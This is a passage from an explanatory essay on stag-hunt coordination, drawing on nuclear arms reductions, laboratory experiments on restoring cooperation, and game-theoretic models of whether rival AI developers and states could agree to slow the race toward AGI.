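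The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and destroying them in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It destroyed about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. Its total nuclear stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992, as they had promised, although the Soviet Union had dissolved by then.

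It is much less clear what Russia did with its own weapons. Sokov and Potter point out in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the two sides had not agreed on any exchange of data or means of verification. Outsiders did not even know how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had at the start, and estimates ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. Russia said in 2005 that all its tactical weapons were in central storage on its own soil. Two years later, a Russian general reported that tactical weapons had been cut by 50 per cent in the air force, 60 per cent in the missile defence troops and 30 per cent on submarines, roughly what Yeltsin had promised.

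The US State Department complained in 2005 that Russia had never publicly reported its progress in destroying its nuclear artillery shells, air-defence warheads and mines. Koch (2018) was still uncertain how fully the Soviet Union and Russia had carried out their pledges. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the State Department's 2022 report found Russia in compliance, but without agreed inspections it is hard to know how reliable that finding is. Gorbachev had offered to negotiate a binding treaty on tactical weapons that included verification. According to Sokov and Potter, the United States was not ready for such talks, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

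The exchange shows that two rivals can make large reductions quickly without a treaty. It is weaker evidence that a costly first move creates trust, because both sides had other reasons to act. Bush wanted to save money and was prepared to go ahead alone. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and precise conventional weapons had replaced short-range nuclear ones in many roles. Two days after Bush's speech, the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* observed that Gorbachev should find most of the steps easy to match, since he had been urging many of them for years. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) also trace Bush's initiatives to earlier proposals by Gorbachev.

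If each side would have given up some of these weapons whatever the other did, that part of the exchange was not a stag hunt. The exchange still required some trust. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior officials in Moscow doubted that the American offer was genuine and had to be persuaded. The prospect of saving an estimated 11 billion roubles may have helped persuade them.

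### When a first move looks like propaganda

An opponent can dismiss a conciliatory step as a trick, or take it as a sign of weakness and press harder. Gorbachev met with the first response when he made a conditional pledge in July 1985. He announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until 1 January, and for longer if the United States also stopped. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the pause, but Gorbachev renewed it several times and kept to it for 19 months, until another American test in February 1987.

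Bidgood and Revill's account of the American reaction fits Kydd's model well. Some US officials believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusually large number of tests just before the pause, and Reagan told reporters that it had no more tests to do. If so, even a hostile Soviet Union could have made the same gesture with little to lose. The United States was also modernising its nuclear forces while the Soviet programme had slowed, so a joint pause would have hindered the Americans more. The Americans also remembered that an earlier Soviet pause, begun in 1958, had ended abruptly three years later.

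The way Gorbachev announced the pause made matters worse. He wrote to Reagan only a day before telling the public, which Jack Matlock, later the US ambassador to Moscow, called typical Soviet procedure "when no agreement is expected". The Americans quickly invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada so they could present the invitation as a counter-offer. The Soviet news agency dismissed it as a distraction.

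Keeping up the pause may have achieved more than announcing it. Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argues that continuing it despite American resistance began to reduce Western distrust. The two governments held six expert meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, carried out a joint verification experiment in 1988, and in 1990 ratified two older treaties limiting tests. Relations were improving for many other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of this the pause caused.

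In 1991, Bush had an American diplomat brief Gorbachev in the morning and telephoned him later that day, before going on television. Both countries had largely finished their military build-ups. From these cases, Bidgood and Revill suggest telling the other side privately first, acting when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation, and taking steps that are costly and hard to reverse. They warn that three cases are too few for general rules.

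A step that is hard to reverse also leaves the first mover more exposed if the other side doesn't follow. Their third case, President Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons, illustrates this danger. The United States began publicly destroying its stocks in 1971, and the decision helped bring about an international ban in 1972. But senior Russian scientists later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances. The Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly continued to develop biological weapons, as Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States had risked less than it might seem, because its review had found these weapons slow, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield.

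## Keeping cooperation going and repairing it

When a group hunts stag every week, somebody will eventually not turn up. No hunter gains by leaving the stag while she expects the others to come, but a single absence can change what she expects.

Suppose Ann and Ben have the payoffs of the running example and have hunted stag together for a few weeks. Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Ben is a steady partner, who misses one hunt in 20, and a 20 per cent chance that he is a wavering one, who misses half. She therefore thinks there is an 86 per cent chance that he will come to the next hunt, well above her threshold of 60 per cent. Then he misses it. A wavering partner is ten times as likely to miss a hunt as a steady one, so she now thinks there is only a 29 per cent chance that he is steady, and a 63 per cent chance that he will come next time.

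That is still just enough. But Ben knows that she waited for him and he didn't come, so he may assume that she won't bother again. If Ann thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this will keep him away when he would otherwise have come, her estimate falls to 57 per cent, and she does better hunting hare. Ben then finds her post empty and draws the same conclusion about her. Neither has gained anything by stopping, and both would still rather share a stag.

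In a larger group, each hunter also has to guess how everyone else interpreted the absence. *Do we all coordinate in the long run* points out that in the weakest-link game, merely suspecting that one other player will choose low effort is a reason to choose it too.

A missed hunt does less damage when the hunter who missed it has a good record. If Ann had been 95 per cent sure that Ben was steady, the same missed hunt would have lowered her estimate to 79 per cent, or 72 per cent after allowing for his doubts about her. A group is therefore most fragile just after it starts to cooperate.

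### Why somebody stayed away

Hunters who have lost confidence in one another usually still want the stag. When asked, they say they would come if they were certain the others would. They feel let down, or foolish for having waited, and talk more about what the others will do than about what they want.

A hunter whose payoffs have changed may answer no. If a hare is now worth 6 to him, he would leave even the most reliable partners, so reassuring him won't help. A smaller change is harder to recognise. If a hare rises in value from 3 to 4, both hunters still prefer the stag, but their threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Two people who were 75 per cent sure of each other will stop hunting stag, and each may accuse the other of losing faith, although neither trusts the other any less. To start again, they need better terms or more confidence in each other.

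Newcomers never saw the group's earlier successes, so they lack the confidence those successes gave older members. They play safe out of ordinary prudence, but older members see that the hunt has worsened since they arrived. Most of the drops in coordination in Weber's growing groups came when somebody joined, and a person who joins just after a failure has seen only failure. *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups* describes an experiment in which people could move from an inefficient group to an efficient one. Admitting one person per period and requiring an entry exam were both effective ways to protect the efficient group. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, found that slow growth also sustained more cooperation than fast growth in a public-good game, a related setting where people are tempted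 to let others contribute.

Sometimes a hunter is at his post but the others can't see him in the fog. To them this feels like a betrayal, and he can't understand why they are angry. Such mistakes are more likely in larger groups. If everyone always comes but each hunter has a 2 per cent chance of going unseen, someone watching nine others will wrongly record at least one absence in about one hunt in six.

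She could wait until the same person seems to have missed two hunts in a row. False alarms would then affect only about one pair of hunts in 280. But if the hunt needs everyone and the absentee really has given up, waiting means that each of the others goes home with nothing once more, instead of with a hare worth 3. The loss from waiting is small only when a hunt can succeed without one person.

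### Room for absences

If ten hunters each turn up 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, they cannot sustain a hunt that needs all ten. A hunter who comes has only a 39 per cent chance that the other nine will too, well below the 60 per cent threshold. If the hunt needs only eight, the chance that at least seven of the other nine come is about 95 per cent, and her average payoff rises from 1.9 to 4.7.

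This spare capacity can also hide a decline. The next table shows what happens to the hunt that needs eight if members leave for good and the rest remain 90 per cent reliable.

| Hunters still taking part | Chance of success for one who comes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95% |
| 9 | 81% |
| 8 | 48% |

The group can lose two people and still catch every stag, but after that the hunt is no longer worth joining. An organiser should therefore track attendance as well as successful hunts.

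Having two more hunters than the stag hunt needs causes a different problem if absentees still get a share of the catch. A hunter who stays away could then collect 5 from the stag and 3 from a hare, so each would like to be one of the two who aren't needed. The arrangement works best if only those who join the hunt get a share.

Even with two people to spare, the hunt will fail about 7 per cent of the time. Over ten hunts, the chance of at least one failure is slightly more than half, so the group will need some way to recover.

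### Restarting with a temporary bonus

In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) first let groups fail, then studied recovery. Fifty-eight groups of four played a weakest-link game as employees of a firm. Each employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. They earned 200 points, minus 5 for every hour of their own effort, plus a bonus for every hour of the group's lowest effort.

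For ten rounds the bonus was only 6. If all four moved from 0 to 10 hours, each gained 10 points, while anyone who moved alone lost 50. For the move to be worthwhile, an employee needed to be 94 per cent sure that each of the other three would also move. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms.

The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms and left it at 6 in the rest. After every round, employees saw all four effort levels, without names. Of the firms that had fallen to zero, 38 got the raise. Ten rounds later, all four employees were working 40 hours in 15 of them, and 11 were still at zero. The lowest effort did not improve in the firms that got no raise.

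Of the 14 firms with the smaller raises, 8 reached full effort, compared with only 7 of the 24 with the largest. The largest raise should have helped more, because an employee had to be only about 71 per cent sure of each colleague with a bonus of 14, compared with 86 per cent with a bonus of 8. Brandts and Cooper could only speculate about why it did so poorly. They think the raise mattered mainly as a signal to everyone at the same moment that it was time to try again. Firms also tended to do better when several employees responded at once by adding 20 hours or more.

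At full effort, a bonus of 14 left the firm with a profit of 260, compared with 1,540 for a bonus of 6, so the firm would want to end the higher bonus as soon as it could. In ten firms, the experimenters cut the bonus from 14 straight back to 6. Two of these firms had not recovered before the cut. Two others continued at full effort. In the remaining six, at least one employee immediately reduced effort, and the outcome depended on how the colleagues reacted. In four of these firms, some colleagues reduced their own effort in the next round, and the firm settled at a lower level. In the other two, the colleagues kept their effort up, and those who had cut back raised theirs again.

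Half of the eight recovered firms therefore kept their gains at the same bonus the experiment had started with. Their employees still needed to be 94 per cent sure of one another, but they had now seen each other work hard. Ten firms are too few to say how often this would happen elsewhere. Firms whose bonus fell only to 10 did better, and their lowest effort rose on average.

Cooperation seems harder to repair when a group has been failing for longer. When the raise to 14 came after 20 rounds instead of 10, employees were just as willing to make a first attempt, but those who tried gave up sooner if the others didn't follow. The difference was modest and statistically reliable only under the less strict of two methods.

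### What a manager can say

Group members can still talk when nobody can pay them to cooperate. In a second experiment, reported in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) directly compared higher bonuses with communication. Employees again spent ten rounds with a bonus of 6, and the lowest effort fell to zero in 77 of 86 firms. In 76 of the firms, another participant, who had been watching, then took over as manager for up to 20 rounds. Managers earned the firm's profits and could set any bonus from 6 to 15. Some could also send free-form messages to their employees, and in some firms the employees could reply to the manager but not write to each other.

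| Average lowest effort after the manager took over | Cleveland | Barcelona | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Manager writes to employees | 15.4 | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| Both write | 28.0 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

The average bonus was between 9 and 10 in all three conditions, so bonuses don't explain the differences. The totals understate the value of letting employees reply, because most firms with one-way messages were in Cleveland and most with two-way messages were in Barcelona, where firms did worse. In Barcelona, one-way messages hardly helped, although only seven firms there used them.

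Without messages, higher bonuses achieved much less than in the first experiment. One likely reason is that employees now saw only the group's lowest effort. If three people worked 40 hours and the fourth did nothing, the others saw only a zero, so nobody could lead by example. Brandts and Cooper report from related work that hiding individual efforts makes a recovery substantially less likely.

Managers did best with plain messages that asked for a particular level of effort, explained that everyone would gain from it, and suggested that the bonus was good, whether or not it was especially high. In firms where the lowest effort had just been zero, profits in a round were 28 per cent higher when the manager asked for effort and 36 per cent higher when the manager set out a long-term plan. Raising the bonus by one point added less than 6 per cent. Effort was lower when managers scolded employees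 after a zero.

These percentages are weaker evidence than the comparison in the table, because Brandts and Cooper decided which firms could send messages but the managers decided what to write. A manager who wrote clearly may also have been better in other ways. The employees' most useful messages contained advice for the manager. One employee wrote "Send us some messages....." to a manager who had only changed the bonus.

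These messages weren't binding, but they helped because one person could use them to tell all four employees the same thing at once, as a manager can also do with a raise. A group with no manager can choose someone to propose a date and a level of effort for the next attempt. Even with messages in both directions, though, the lowest effort in a group averaged only about half the maximum.

### Leaving people out

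People can also switch partners after a failure. In *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2016), players in medium-sized and large groups could choose whom they interacted with. Players who chose high effort excluded those who chose low effort, and the excluded players responded by raising their effort. Groups of both sizes reached full efficiency, and players were about 50 per cent better off overall than in groups where they could not choose.

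The threat of exclusion gives a low-effort player a reason to change that doesn't depend on trust, since he would lose access to the people who make high effort worthwhile. He also needs a way to rejoin, or he has nothing to gain by improving. Too much movement between groups can undo this effect. In the model by Li and colleagues, when people move very often, belonging to a group is no longer tied to behaving as its members do, so successful groups stop protecting high effort.

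Exclusion suits the weakest-link game because the group can work without the player it excludes, and the lowest effort in the group may rise as soon as he leaves. It is much less useful when the group needs him. If a hunt needs all ten hunters, excluding one reduces everybody's payoff from 5 to 3. The other nine each lose as much as he does, so he has good reason to doubt that they will exclude him.

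If the hunt needs eight of the ten, the group can exclude one person and still have a good chance of success, but not two, as the earlier table shows. Excluding someone who would never have come does not change the others' chance of success, but excluding a normally reliable hunter because of one absence, or because nobody saw him in the fog, lowers it from 95 to 81 per cent.

If a group needs an unreliable member for the hunt, its threat to hunt without him is empty. It can make the threat credible by training a replacement or redesigning the hunt so that it needs fewer people. It can also exclude him from something else that he values and the others can enjoy without him.

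### Stable or merely untested

Long success may mean that the hunters trust each other, or that nothing has yet tempted or alarmed them. Ten of Brandts and Cooper's firms kept the bonus of 14 to the end, and they appeared stable, with nine finishing at the same lowest effort as ten rounds earlier. But when other firms lost that bonus, half of those that had recovered slid back.

The number of successes is weak evidence by itself. A group whose hunts fail one time in seven still has almost a 5 per cent chance of 20 successes in a row. And if there were no hares around during those 20 hunts, they show very little about what the hunters will do when a hare runs past.

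A group's behavior after something went wrong is more informative. If a member missed a hunt and the others came to the next one anyway, the group did what four of the six wavering firms failed to do. Other good signs are that people kept coming when the safe option became more attractive and that newcomers took part fully from their first hunt.

An observer can also ask each member privately how likely the others are to come, and compare the answers with the threshold. In the running example, two hunters who both say 65 per cent may have cooperated for years, but one missed hunt could stop them, while two who both say 95 per cent could continue after one. If the others all doubt the same member, the observer should find out whether the hunt can succeed without him.

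When people act out of sight, a record with no lapses may mean that nobody is checking, because careful checks usually find a few. Asking who would notice an absence, and how soon, can help an observer judge the record.

An organiser who is still unsure can arrange a mild test. If a hunt needs eight of ten people, she can announce that one of them will be away next week and see whether the rest come. If each of the remaining nine is 90 per cent likely to come, anyone who does come has an 81 per cent chance of success. Coming is therefore still the better choice, and those who stay at home show that a small added risk is enough to put them off.

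## Whether the race between AI developers is a stag hunt

Companies and states are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of intellectual work. Some hope to go on to build superintelligence, which would far surpass anyone. Many of them also fear that such systems could escape human control, with disastrous results for everyone. If this is a stag hunt, holding back corresponds to hunting the stag and racing to hunting the hare, although racing protects a developer only from being left behind, not from a disaster. The comparison holds only if a developer would hold back when certain that its rivals were doing so.

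### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but first reconstruct the argument for it. Advocates of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it first, and that some rival is racing or soon will. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, as in any prisoner's dilemma.

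*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the August 2026 forum post that supplied the earlier nuclear weapons example, quotes two writers who expect a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because countries could break out of it too easily, and one that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if attacked. But Ash says that if AGI is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it is the same act as using it, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

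Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. But they think nobody can be certain of that, and that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race too. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, and they list dangers that racing adds, such as a preventive war started by a country that expects to lose the race. On their account, a country races because it expects the other side to race, just as a hunter in a stag hunt goes after a hare because he expects the other hunter to do so.

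### The case for a stag hunt

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* includes the catastrophe in the payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If the winner of the race keeps its system under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. With probability *q*, the winner loses control and both sides lose *D*. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

These are the payoffs to one side if *q* is 0.2 and *D* is 9.

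| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2.6 |
| Build | −1.0 | −1.8 |

This is a stag hunt. A side that builds while the other holds back is certain to win, but the expected harm from a catastrophe outweighs the value of the prize. If the other side holds back, a side prefers to do the same when *q* is above 1/(1 + *D*). Ash's 50 per cent is therefore right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The boundary falls to 10 per cent if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

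Crossing that boundary doesn't make cooperation likely. The belief threshold in this model is (1 − *q*)/(*qD*). With *D* at 9, each side must be 90 per cent sure that the other will cooperate when *q* is 0.11, 63 per cent sure when it is 0.15, and 44 per cent sure when it is 0.2. The post notes that the penalty for losing the race has no effect on whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect the threshold. If the penalty is 5 instead of 1, the 44 per cent rises to 71 per cent. Ash's fear of a rival who builds in secret is therefore a good reason to demand more assurance, even in a stag hunt.

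*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe which would hit both sides cancels out of their calculations, so both race. In the post's model, it cancels out only when the rival builds, because the chance of catastrophe is then 20 per cent whatever a country does. The country may as well compete for the prize in that case. If the rival holds back, there is danger only if the country itself builds.

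The model leaves out much that could matter. It assumes that the first superintelligence prevents any later one, and that two sides racing are no more likely to lose control than one side building alone. A reader also objected that getting superintelligence early could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that government leaders don't seem to think this way, but heads of AI companies might.

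### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds the possibility that one state is ahead. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and four quantities determine the payoffs.

- **The capability gap, Δ,** is how far the leading state is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage, *W*,** runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*.
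- **The cost of losing control, *C*,** falls on both states, and can be greater than the value of a safe win.
- **Uncertainty, σ,** stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formula, it determines how often the state that is behind wins anyway.

Each state also has a safety level *s*, the chance that it keeps control if it wins. This is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If state *i* has safety level *s<sub>i</sub>* and its rival *s<sub>j</sub>*, its expected payoff is

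P(*i* wins) × [*s<sub>i</sub>* − (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s<sub>j</sub>*)*C*].

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>). If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state gains the equivalent of an extra lead of 0.15.

Suppose two equal states have *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 4. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.50. A state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time, but winning is then worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 4, or 0.25, so its expected payoff is 0.20. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

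| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Race | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Roussel and colleagues call the region where both states prefer to pause together but fear pausing alone Trust. For two equal states, it covers values of *C* from about 1.6 to 8.9, but the confidence they need varies widely within that range.

| Cost of losing control, *C* | How sure each state must be that the other will pause |
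|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | It races even if it is certain |
| 2 | 79 per cent |
| 4 | 31 per cent |
| 8 | 3 per cent |
| Above 8.9 | It pauses whatever the other does |

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the Trust region runs from about 0.8 to 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because cutting corners no longer reliably wins the race. If σ doubles to 0.2, the region runs from about 0.8 to 2.2, so each of the two states in the example would pause whatever the other did.

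A capability gap can give the two states different incentives. With a gap of 0.1 and *C* = 2, the leader would pause if its rival did, but the rival would race, so both race. With a gap of 0.2 and *C* = 3, the leader pauses regardless, but the laggard still races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion, and trust cannot fix it. If *C* rises to 4, the laggard prefers to pause as well. Anyone trying to arrange a pause should therefore first find out what the laggard would do.

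In this model, one of the states always ends up with superintelligence, even if both pause. The 0.50 payoff comes from the chance of winning safely later. The model doesn't include a payoff for a lasting ban, under which nobody wins. With *C* = 4, a state racing unopposed would expect 0.25, so it would break any ban it valued at less than that.

### When developers choose how fast to go

A company can also slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good.

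The outcome depends on how dangerous a race would be. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the constant rate of disaster that would make a race equally costly.

| Rate of disaster | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not a lasting slow pace |
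| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or a slow pace |
| Above 1 | A slow pace, but not an all-out race |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Both firms would rather keep pace with safety research, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader who slows while the rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, just below the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. Below 0.5, the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma either, because both firms earn more by racing together than by going slowly together. Other people may still be worse off, since the firms in the model care only about their own profits.

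Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. When it moves at 90 per cent of the firms' top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint possible. Trust matters in another model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), because firms may suspect that a rival will never stop. When they trust each other moderately, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria.

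Restraint is harder when more firms compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

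Suppose, for example, that a safe success is worth 10 to the winner, but 40 per cent of successes end in a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20. Success is then worth −2 on average to the winner, so a firm with no rivals wouldn't attempt it. But if nine others are racing, a firm that drops out expects −8, while one that stays in has a one in ten chance of winning and expects −7.4. Each firm would stop if it were sure the others would too, so this is a stag hunt. With two firms, each has to be at least 60 per cent sure that the other will stop. With ten, each has to be about 94 per cent sure of every other firm stopping, if they decide independently.

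In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to slowing down leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The commitment has to be credible, which suggests that the firm would be tempted to speed up again once the others had slowed down. In a stag hunt, a firm that saw the others slow down would want to stay slow. This difference may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while they race, since common rules would also bind their rivals.

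*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides a firm's reasons to hurry into impatience, disregard for the danger to others, and competition with rivals. A firm that knew its rivals would hold back would still have reasons to hurry, because it would still be impatient and would still ignore harm to other people.

### Why inspection weakens near the finish

In most of these models, players either see at once what their rivals do or make a single choice. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh instead let firms hide new capabilities until release. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain a slow pace only if the delay before release is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone can respond.

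RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, October 2026) is mainly about secret cheating. In the first stage of its model, each rival state decides how much more closely to oversee its own AI industry than domestic reasons require. In the second, the states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each period, a state can comply with an agreement to hold back, race openly, or pretend to comply while racing in secret.

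Oversight comes first because a state that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to others that they are complying. This first stage can itself fail as a stag hunt does. Both states may want a verifiable agreement, but a state that doubts the other will be transparent may see no point in being transparent itself. The state that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether restraint is feasible, much as the lowest effort sets the result in the weakest-link game. Sytsma and Moon therefore suggest helping a rival build its oversight through technical assistance or shared monitoring.

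Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheat would suffer too. The risk of detection has to deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first, and it can do so only while there is time left to punish that state. Using the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose cheating gains a state 1 in the current period and inspectors catch half of all cheating. Once they catch a cheat, both sides race until AGI arrives, and the cheat loses 1 in each remaining period.

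If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each period, nine more periods remain on average, and the expected punishment is 4.5, far more than the gain from cheating. If the chance is 40 per cent, only 1.5 periods remain on average, and the expected punishment falls to 0.75, which is less than the gain. Once AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the next period, even inspectors who catch every cheater can't deter cheating.

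According to RAND, when AGI seems close, only measures tied to what happens after it arrives may still work. States would have to create these early, while they can still punish each other by ordinary means. One such measure might be a share of AGI's benefits that a state would forfeit if it cheated. But if the winner could dominate everyone else, it is hard to see who would enforce the forfeit.

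### Pledges backed by penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which pledges work only because somebody punishes those who break them. Developers either take safety precautions or skip them and move faster. A developer that wins by skipping them may suffer a setback and lose all its gains, but the setback doesn't harm its rival.

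Suppose that skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, and that the final prize is far larger than any earlier profits. Comparing developers who always take precautions with developers who never do then gives the following games.

| Chance of a setback | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 33 per cent | Both do better if both skip precautions |
| 33 to 67 per cent | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67 to 78 per cent | Stag hunt in which skipping precautions is risk-dominant |
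| Above 78 per cent | Stag hunt in which taking precautions is risk-dominant |

Han and colleagues treat the two middle rows as one zone, where imitation leads developers to skip precautions although they would do better as a group by taking them. Punishing every developer that skips them would help there, but it would also suppress useful risk-taking in the top row. Han and colleagues instead let pairs of developers promise each other to take precautions. A developer that refuses to promise goes unpunished, but one that breaks its promise loses speed. Either an outside institution imposes this penalty or the other developer does, giving up some of its own speed.

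In the model, this arrangement leads to the socially better outcome across the whole range of risks, but this result doesn't show that unenforced pledges would do the same. A group with no outside institution would need to catch a cheating rival in time and have some way to slow that rival down.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race of this kind online. They analysed data from 338 participants, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which advanced the company by 1 step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

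The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were level. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, the strongest pattern was that people responded to their rivals. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

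The effect in the title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis ignored each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

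The game wasn't a stag hunt, either. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player who did the same would earn 59. A player who chose Unsafe once would earn about 99 on average, winning the whole prize at a setback risk of no more than 10 per cent. The rival bore none of that risk, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm everyone. The experiment suggests that unsafe behaviour can spread from one competitor to another, but it doesn't show whether people would hold back if they shared the danger and trusted each other.

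### How bad each player expects the catastrophe to be

The formal models show what follows from a given set of payoffs, but they don't establish what the payoffs are. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, changing *C* alone turns a stable race into a stable pause. The 15 per cent risk they assign to a racing state is also a judgement. In the surveys they cite, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, but other experts disagree, and a survey can't measure how much a pause would reduce the danger.

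Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on what the decision-makers believe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks it is probably not negligible. The post concludes that by their own standards cooperation should be possible, but that also depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. At 10 per cent, a leader would hold back alongside a rival only if a catastrophe seemed more than nine times as bad as winning seemed good, and none of these statements gives that ratio.

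Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. These are evidence of concern among researchers and the public, but weaker evidence of how a president or chief executive would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states are not single decision-makers, and that a leader facing an election may put short-term interests first.

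The players may also disagree about the danger. Suppose that both sides in the post's model think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts its probability at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. The worried side would hold back if it trusted the other. The sceptical side would race even if it trusted its rival completely, and if the worried side knows this, it will race too. More reassurance wouldn't help, because the sceptic would need evidence of the danger. Preferably it could check that evidence for itself, since a rival would tell it to slow down whether the rival was worried or merely wanted to get ahead.

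## What AI developers have pledged and done

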